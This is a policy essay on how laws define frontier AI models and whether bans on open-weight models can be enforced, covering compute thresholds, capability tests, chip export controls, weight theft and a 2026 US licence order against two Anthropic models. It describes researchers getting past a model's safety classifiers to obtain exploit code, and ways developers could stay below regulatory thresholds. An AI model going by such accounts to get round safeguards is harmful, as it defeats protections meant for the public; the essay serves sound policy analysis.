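The European Union and California both use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More operations generally produce a more capable model. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* adds that a developer can estimate the number before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. A compute rule also costs little to administer, because few companies can afford enough chips to reach a high threshold.

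The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (*Beyond Training*, 2026). California's SB 53 sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| What counts | All the computing used for training, added together | The original training run, plus fine-tuning and other material changes |
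| What follows | Duties to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents | Duties to publish information and report serious incidents, with more for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Who can change the line | The European Commission | The state legislature |

The EU's threshold is only a presumption. A developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of crossing it but can argue that its model is an exception, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Commission can also add models below the threshold because of their number of users or their access to tools.

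California's definition is harder to change. An earlier draft let the state's Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that only the legislature can adopt them.

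The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can check which models meet it. The first two points favour a definition based on training compute over one based on tests of ability, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. But outsiders can't easily check compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that governments rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to verify them.

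### The same ability for less computing power

Developers keep improving their training methods and data, so each year they need less computing power to reach the same level of ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an older estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the computing power needed halved about every 8.4 months, which is nearly a threefold fall each year. At a threefold rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 10^25, the EU's line, in just over two years.

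Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold a year. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher estimate for developers matching abilities that others have already reached.

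| Yearly fall | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time to reach the EU's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| Tenfold (Ho's best guess) | 10^25 | 10^24 | 12 months |
| Fiftyfold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Ho's best guess is that the ability would take only 10^23 operations after three years. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives that as the level above which EU guidelines start to treat a model that generates language as general-purpose. Anyone who can match a 10^26 model with slightly less computing power is already below California's threshold.

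The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A threshold that tracks the most advanced models should therefore rise fivefold a year, while one that tracks a specific dangerous ability should fall tenfold a year. If both started at 10^26, they would be at 2.5 × 10^27 and 10^24 after two years, a factor of 2,500 apart, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes.

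SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes that keep the definition at the frontier, so they will probably raise the threshold. But the law also includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. If Ho is right, such models could pose those risks within a year or two of the first model with the dangerous ability.

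These estimates are shaky. Ho warns that developers often keep their compute figures secret and may tune models to do well on the tests researchers use to compare them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also suggests that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. In that case, abilities would reach small developers more slowly than the table implies. But the experiments behind this finding used at most about 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of California's line.

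A legal threshold based on hacking ability might also fall more slowly than the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, because a model that finds only security holes that companies fixed two years ago isn't much use to a criminal.

American export law has already had trouble with a similar threshold. In the 1990s it defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, and the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly to protect American manufacturers. Eventually the metric itself became obsolete, and LawAI reports that the controls were ineffective at best for several years.

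A definition can avoid this by comparing models with the current best. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a definition that covers any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, so nobody has to revise a number. But a dangerous model leaves the category once it falls further behind, which is about when copying its abilities becomes cheap enough for many people.

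### Why training compute predicts less than it did

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that nearly every major law on frontier AI assumed that larger pretraining runs were the main way to make better models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Pretraining used to take about 99 per cent of training compute, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. By mid-2025, later stages probably took 10 to 20 per cent, and researchers expected that share to grow. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its earlier GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model.

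Models also perform better when they use more computing power to answer a question. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and does better on many tasks the longer it works. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at programming and mathematics, though its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. Two customers can now get different abilities from the same weights, depending on how much computing power they pay for per answer.

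Training compute also doesn't measure what people connect to a model. A model with access to a network scanner can do more harm than the same model in a chat window. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dozens of small models working together may be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is far below the compute threshold.

Distillation, training a small model on a large one's answers, weakens the link further. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 per cent of the original's abilities and took about 3 per cent as much computing power to train. At that ratio, a developer could use 10^26 operations to train a large model, keep it in-house and sell a small one trained with 3 × 10^24.

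Lawmakers would have to decide whether to add the large model's training to the small model's total. SB 53 expressly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, but its definition doesn't mention computing used to produce training data. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for training and 3 × 10^25 to generate the data would exceed California's threshold only if both figures counted. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about failed training runs and models that keep learning after release.

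Unclear counting rules help anyone who wants to stay below the line. Toner and Fist compare this to American banking, where financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000 and many customers split large payments to stay under that amount. *Beyond Training* cites several ways to build a frontier model with too little training to cross the line, such as reusing parts of existing models or using more computing power for each answer.

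EU guidelines generally presume that a modified model is a new one if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model usually takes far less compute than that, but it may make the model much more dangerous.

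Regulators can still use compute as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look, since developers wouldn't keep enlarging their training runs if it made no difference. But a model below the compute threshold isn't necessarily safe. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that SB 53's threshold would miss the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although US government tests had found their safeguards much easier to bypass than those of similar American models.

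### Testing for the ability itself

A definition based on abilities doesn't drift in the same way, because an ability stays the same however cheaply a developer produces it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, used such a definition alongside a compute threshold. It covered large general-purpose models that performed very well at tasks such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or automatically finding and exploiting security holes. Models with safeguards were still covered, which made sense where someone might steal or publish the weights.

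Someone still has to decide what counts as performing very well. Evaluators may ask the model biology exam questions, or give it tools and a budget for breaking into a simulated company network. They often switch off the model's safeguards before testing it.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra at a median cost of $168. The network had no active defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start, so the result doesn't prove that they could take over a well-guarded company's network. But nobody had deliberately planted a way in, and both models had to do original security research to succeed.

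OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed to take over this network. A law that banned models able to do so would not have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, but its failure showed only that it didn't succeed with the tools, instructions and budget that the evaluators gave it. A criminal might have better tools or more patience. The model might also have failed by bad luck. If a model succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts, it has a 60 per cent chance of failing ten tests in a row, but an attacker who tries 100 times has a 99.4 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At $168 each, 100 attempts would cost $16,800.

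A pass mark can also become outdated quickly. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat even the institute's small, weakly defended network. By December two models were beating the hardest network every time, so a regulator could no longer use that test to judge which of them was more dangerous. A law should therefore name the ability and let an authority choose the test. It should also treat a negative result as valid only for a limited time and only for the tools the evaluators used.

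Tests of ability come too late for a rule on training, because evaluators need a model that is at least partly trained. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if a developer came under the law only after finding a dangerous ability, it would have a good reason not to look for one. Legislators could avoid this by using another measure, such as compute or company size, to decide who has to test.

### The same skill, for attack and defence

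Even an accurate test of hacking ability can't show whether a model will do more harm than good. A company that hires experts to attack its own network would welcome a model that could take over the network for $168. Defenders also write working attacks, to check that a security hole is real and decide which holes to repair first. A law that allowed models that find holes but restricted those that write working attacks would therefore also restrict a tool that defenders use.

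The harm from a model's hacking skill depends partly on who gets the model first. If a hospital uses a model to find 100 holes in its software and repairs 95 of them in a month, a criminal who gets the model that month needs only one of the remaining five to break in. If the criminal gets it three months later, the hospital may have repaired those too. A high score on a hacking test is therefore a better reason to give defenders early access than to ban the model.

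A definition should also take into account what a model adds to people's existing means of causing harm. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Without the quoted words, the exclusion would also cover dangerous instructions that people could find only because an earlier model had published them.

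### Counting users

The number of users is a good guide to harms that grow with use, such as a fault in a chatbot that millions of people consult about their health, but not to rare catastrophes. Claude Mythos Preview went to only about fifty organisations at first, and the research prototype mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face had no customers. The provider of a hosted model can easily count its accounts, but nobody can reliably count the people who run an open-weight model.

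### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large developers rather than to particular models. Their illustrative threshold is $1 billion a year in spending on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. A company would be covered if it spent more than that in the previous year or planned to spend that much in the current one.

They argue that companies change more slowly than models, and that legislators understand budgets better than training methods. A rule on companies can also cover dangers that don't come from any one model. For example, a developer might fail to stop a foreign government from stealing a new training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Under the EU's or California's threshold, a developer can dispute whether an updated model is a new one. A law on companies could require regular reports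 on any major new abilities, whether or not the developer calls the model new.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers to banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does later. The bank comparison fits hosted models but not published weights.

A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law can already treat companies under common control as one, and SB 53 combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. There are so few frontier developers that a regulator would probably notice if one tried to split itself up. A revenue threshold leaves a more obvious gap than a spending threshold. A start-up that had raised $3 billion but sold nothing would fall below California's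 $500 million revenue threshold and so have only the lighter duties.

A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities won't stay limited to large companies. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar each year. If the number of operations needed to train a model with a given ability also falls tenfold each year, the training cost falls about fifteenfold. A $500 million training run would then cost about $34 million after one year and just over $2 million after two. A spending threshold that needs little revision to keep up with the frontier would therefore soon miss companies that could match the most dangerous model of a year or two earlier.

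It would also miss a person who merely holds a copy, since downloading a file involves no research spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, and admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They say strict rules on possession and use might become necessary if such models spread widely, but warn that these rules would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They have more confidence in spending heavily to protect power grids and other essential systems.

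### Combining triggers

A law with two triggers covers more models if either one is enough than if a model must meet both. Drafts of California's SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024, used both approaches. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough that they could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. As training methods improved, the second condition would have covered models trained with fewer operations, though developers and regulators could have argued about what was reasonable to expect. The final version dropped that condition and covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. That protected small companies but left out dangerous models that cost less to train.

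A regulator that uses a compute threshold to decide which models to test saves money but misses some dangerous ones. If developers released 1,000 general-purpose models a year, four of them might have a dangerous ability, with three above the threshold and one below it. At $100,000 a test, testing every model would cost $100 million. If only 20 models were above the threshold, testing those would cost $2 million and could find three of the four. Also testing the 30 models below the threshold that score best on ordinary benchmarks would cost another $3 million, and the fourth dangerous model would probably be among them.

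The most workable definition would therefore combine developer size, training compute, test results and a list of named models. Large developers would have to test all their models, and anyone else would have to test a model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Models found to be dangerous would face stricter rules on supply. The authority would also need the power to test models below the compute threshold and add them to the list, much as the European Commission can designate models below its own threshold. People who only hold copies would have to rely on the list, because they usually can't find out how much compute was used to train a model or afford to test what it can do.

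## Can the rules be enforced when a model can be copied?

Suppose a company in China publishes the weights of a model, and American testers then find that it can take over well-guarded computer networks. The US government bans the model. It can't punish the developer, which has no staff or property in the United States, and people in dozens of countries already have copies. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could enforce one. The answers depend largely on the size of the file and the machines needed to run the model.

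### Easy to copy, expensive to run

According to *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model, a set of 2.8 trillion numbers, in July 2026. Developers often compress each number to half a byte, which would make the file about 1.4 terabytes, small enough to fit on a portable drive. Downloading it would take about three hours on a fast office connection of one gigabit per second, or 31 hours on a home connection a tenth as fast.

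A model can answer at normal speed only if the chips running it hold all its weights in memory. Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, and Kimi K3's weights alone would fill ten of them. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so an operator would need two servers, at a cost of several hundred thousand dollars. Graham Webster writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that running the most capable open models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. The graphics card in a good gaming computer could hold only about 2 per cent of Kimi K3. Hobbyists can keep the rest in ordinary memory or on a drive, but the model answers very slowly.

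But people can rent the servers instead of buying them. If a chip rents for $4 an hour, 16 of them cost $64 an hour, or about $3,000 for a weekend. Most people who wanted to run a banned model properly would therefore need a cloud provider, and a government can regulate the providers in its own country.

### Whom could a ban reach?

Download sites would be the easiest target. Hugging Face is an American company, so it would probably remove the model within hours if threatened with a large fine. But the Chinese company Alibaba runs a similar site called ModelScope, and people can send large files directly to one another over networks such as BitTorrent.

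Amazon, Google and Microsoft could quickly stop offering a banned model as a ready-made service. They know less about what customers run on rented chips. A law could make them check the identity of anyone who rents more than a few chips, and investigate reports of banned models. A customer could still rename the file, or rent chips in a country without such a law.

Most companies would obey a ban, because they have lawyers, auditors and employees who might report them. But they would have trouble finding out whether they were using the banned model. Developers often make new models by fine-tuning old ones. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face alone. A hospital might buy appointment software without knowing which model it contains.

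The United States has banned foreign software in a similar way. In 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus program to Americans or providing them with updates. People who kept using the program faced no penalty, but antivirus software loses most of its value without updates. Model weights keep working without them, so a ban on supplying models would do less to reduce their use.

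People who run the model on their own machines would mostly escape enforcement. The police would rarely know who had a copy, and anyone who had downloaded the model before the ban would no longer need a website or a cloud provider.

### Is a ban with so many gaps worth having?

The AI reporter Tony Peng thinks a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, because people abroad would download the weights within minutes. MacCarthy (2026) quotes this view in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* but disagrees. Governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some criminals still get them. MacCarthy argues that a dangerous model would become as unattractive to ordinary users as stolen credit cards if Hugging Face and the large cloud providers had to refuse it, but accepts that American law can't easily reach data centres and companies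 in other countries.

Suppose 1,000 criminals would use the model if a website offered it for $20 a month, but only 100 would find a copy, rent chips abroad and set it up themselves. The ban would keep the model from 900 of them, which could prevent a lot of theft and extortion. But the other 100 would include the most skilled gangs, and a foreign intelligence service could easily get a copy too. So Peng's objection is strong for dangers that a single determined attacker could cause, but much weaker for ordinary crime.

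Criminals can also switch to another model. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. A reseller might open accounts under false names, or take over other people's accounts, and sell access to customers the provider would have refused.

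A ban on an open model would probably send some attackers to these resellers. That would still help a little, because a provider can close attackers' accounts when it detects them. But the agency also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Banning the most dangerous open model would do little to stop attacks that much weaker models can carry out.

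### How far behind are open models?

Open models have come close to the best closed ones in general ability. According to Lawfare, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, one independent index ranked it third among all models and another second, though Moonshot said it "still trails the most powerful proprietary models". *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) reported the same month that another Chinese model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, had ranked in the top three on leading tests.

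The gap may be wider for hacking. Graham Webster cites an analysis by the American and British governments that rated recent Chinese models as significantly behind in offensive cyber abilities. A dangerous ability is therefore likely to appear first in a closed model, which gives governments some warning before anyone publishes the weights of a model with the same ability. The warning may come only a few months ahead, so a government that waited for it before writing a law would probably be too late.

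### What Washington considered

Senator Josh Hawley proposed the broadest ban. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised American developers with a very capable open-weight model, he introduced a bill to prohibit imports of AI technology developed in China. A wilful violation could have led to 20 years in prison. Because downloading a file can count as importing it, hobbyists as well as companies could have been prosecuted. Congress has not passed the bill.

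According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Trump administration considered narrower measures in 2025, but officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all of them.

| Measure considered in 2025 | What it would have done |
|---|---|
| Entity List | Put several Chinese developers on a trade blacklist, so that Americans would need a licence to deal with them |
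| Security advisory | Warned American companies about the risks of Chinese developers |
| Order on hosting | Let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches |
| Supply-chain rules | Restricted Chinese open models under existing powers over foreign technology |

The order on hosting would have applied to American cloud companies, where a national ban is most effective, without making criminals of people who had downloaded a file. But no host can guarantee that a large model is secure, whichever country it comes from, so the order might have amounted to a complete ban on hosting.

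In 2026 a panel of government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, June 2026). The list mainly restricts what Americans may send to a company, so listing DeepSeek might not have stopped anyone from downloading its published weights, though it would have made cautious businesses avoid them.

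Kimi K3 revived the idea of a ban in July. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. A source told Axios that every three to five months, these developers or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open models. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said he had not taken part in any such conversation about Chinese models (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)).

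Existing export law would have been little help. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a worldwide licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule also exempted a closed model if its training took less computing power than a developer would need to match the best open model. The release of a strong open Chinese model could therefore have exempted weaker closed American models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before it was to take effect in May 2025, and Cheung and Wang found in August 2026 that nothing had replaced it.

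A ban would also hurt honest users. Many American companies use Chinese models because they are cheaper and about as good. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite other countries to retaliate. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, warns that closing down American open models would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones. The day after the United States required a licence for two hosted American models in June 2026, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as available across borders.

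MacCarthy would instead test every model, open or closed, American or foreign, and ban only those that failed. This is easier to justify than a ban by country, since an American model with the same abilities would be just as dangerous once published. As of August, however, the administration's voluntary review programme apparently left out open-weight models.

### Only Beijing can stop the first copy

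Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. The Chinese government could have stopped the publication between those dates, which no American ban could have done. Graham Webster has no doubt that Beijing has this power, and infers that officials didn't see an unacceptable risk in the models published so far.

China has several reasons to allow open models. Its companies are short of advanced chips, so they struggle to serve customers while training the next model. Chinese banks, ministries and the army can run published models on their own computers, so no foreign supplier can cut them off. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, told an interviewer that Americans wouldn't accept a hosted service from a Chinese company, so the company had to publish its models to enter their market.

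Chinese scholars are nevertheless proposing limits. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers would register basic models with the authorities, submit frontier models to a security assessment and export controls, and generally not publish models that bear on national security. The scholar Huang Li would forbid publishing any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find security holes. Taken literally, the rule about security holes would cover almost any model that programs well.

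None of this is law yet, but the Ministry of Commerce has discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. One Zhipu engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing such models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to use them on a dangerous scale. That argument is only partly reassuring, because Zhipu profits from publishing its models and people can rent computing power.

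The two governments do have a common interest, since criminals could use a published Chinese model to attack hospitals in Shanghai as easily as in Chicago. MacCarthy suggests starting with a narrow agreement on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If both countries stopped their own developers from publishing the most dangerous models, each would have far fewer copies to track down.

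### Controlling the chips

Advanced AI chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, so governments can control them more easily than files. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The United States already bans sales of its most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies have got round the ban by renting such chips in other countries.

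The Commerce Department tried to close this gap with a rule on 16 November 2026. Overseas data centres that serve companies from countries such as China, Russia and Iran must now identify their end users (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Exporters also need new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

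Enforcement can be slow even for chips. In 2024, American officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company they suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and the criminal investigation was still open in November 2026.

Chip controls have probably slowed Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5 per cent as much computing power as the United States and was two years behind as a result. But two months later, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot ranked third in the world. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes such results partly to more efficient algorithms and model designs.

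Export controls would do little to stop a gang from running published weights, because an inspector won't notice 16 missing chips among the millions sold each year. Hardware controls are more useful for limiting the scale of an attack. If 16 chips can run 50 agents at once, an attacker who wants 5,000 agents needs 1,600 chips, and a cloud provider is much more likely to ask questions about that order. This advantage shrinks as models become more efficient. If the number of chips needed for a given ability halved every year, a job that needs 16 chips today would need one after four years.

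### When someone steals the weights

A law could limit a dangerous closed model to a few licensed companies with good security. The law would fail if someone stole a copy of the model from one of them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to attack a developer, including bribing its staff and getting a spy hired.

The size of the file that holds a model's weights makes theft harder. A million answers of 4,000 characters each come to about 4 gigabytes. If a small provider capped the data leaving the machines that hold its weights at 10 gigabytes a day, it could still serve its customers, but a thief would need 140 days to send out a 1.4-terabyte file. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing data like this. A regulator could make such limits a condition of holding the weights and send inspectors to check them. That would do more to stop a thief who works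 for a foreign government than a long prison sentence would.

Chinese officials worry about theft too. In their meetings with developers, they raised the idea of making it an offence under the National Security Law to leak or steal AI technology.

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weights, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. In April 2026 a White House memo accused foreign organisations, mainly Chinese ones, of doing this to American models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). Guarding the weights doesn't prevent distillation, so the provider has to notice suspicious accounts, including groups of accounts that look harmless individually.

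### Searching for copies

After a theft or a ban, a government might want to find the remaining copies. Some internet companies look for known child abuse images by comparing each file's digital fingerprint with a list. Fingerprints would work badly for model weights, because fine-tuning or compressing a model changes most of the numbers in its file. A scanner that could recognise altered copies would have to examine files much more closely. It would also have to run on everyone's computer, since the authorities wouldn't know where to look.

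Apple's experience suggests how people would react. In 2021 it announced a plan to check photographs on customers' phones against a list of known abuse images before the phones uploaded them. Security researchers warned that governments could demand searches for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan the next year.

The police could look for heavy use of electricity instead. Sixteen H200 chips draw about 11 kilowatts at full power, roughly as much as nine average American homes. Police have found indoor cannabis farms by detecting the heat from their powerful lamps, but in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant before they point a heat detector at a house. Police routinely search a single suspect's home with a warrant, but searching millions of computers would greatly invade people's privacy and still miss a copy on an unplugged drive.

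### What is a delay worth?

If a ban can't remove every copy, its main benefit is that fewer people have the model in the first months. Suppose 100,000 organisations have a security hole that the model can exploit, and every three months half of those still exposed repair it. Suppose also that each criminal with the model can attack 20 organisations every three months. The 1,000 criminals in the earlier example would carry out 20,000 attacks in the first three months without a ban, but 2,000 with one, because only 100 of them could still get the model. If the other 900 then found a way to use it, half the organisations would already have repaired the hole, and after a year only about 6,000 would still be exposed.

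The calculation is different for a danger that defenders can't reduce quickly, such as a model that helps people make a new virus. Suppose such a model would create a 1 per cent chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion. Delaying its spread by six months would avoid about half a year's risk, worth $5 billion on average. After that, the danger would be as great as before unless someone had used the time to prepare vaccines or make laboratories more secure. The ban would be worth much less if determined attackers had the model from the first day.

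Governments may act only after the damage is visible. *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that once criminals had used open models to do billions of dollars of damage, there would be a panic and a ban. Such a ban could stop developers from publishing the next model, but the criminals would keep the models they already had.

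## What happened when the United States required a licence for two models?

A government can make a company switch off a hosted model in an evening, but it can't do the same to a published model because nobody can delete every copy. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its customers were foreigners, so it shut both models off for everyone.

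### One model, two kinds of customer

Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. They share the same underlying model but differ in their safeguards and in who can buy them. Anyone could use Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), one of its most important protections is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check customers' requests and the model's answers for hacking. When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. It also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

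Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only partners in Project Glasswing could use it. Anthropic started the programme in April with about fifty organisations it had chosen for Mythos Preview. By early June the programme had roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Security teams can now apply through a verification programme, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current version as available to vetted organisations. A volunteer who maintains widely used software alone may not count as an organisation. The volunteer could use Fable, but its classifiers may block a search for security holes, even in the volunteer's own code.

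### A day of phone calls

On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned launch, and that the government hadn't objected.

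The two sides describe the Friday differently. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior official called export controls "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. But a source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified national security threat.

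The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5.21 p.m., and customers had lost access by about 10 p.m. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

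### How serious was the flaw?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several security holes and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same holes, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic also objected that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps like the one Amazon's researchers had used, and argued that no developer could launch a new model if each gap led to a recall.

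Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with it. More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. They wrote that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

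The government's best argument is that Fable and Mythos are the same model, so only the safeguards stop the public from using it as an extremely strong hacking tool. Amazon found a gap in those safeguards within days of the launch, and a criminal might later find a bigger one, so the argument doesn't depend on this particular flaw. An official told Axios that other models weren't a national security threat because none had passed the level of Mythos. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that Fable and Mythos had to stay offline until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call.

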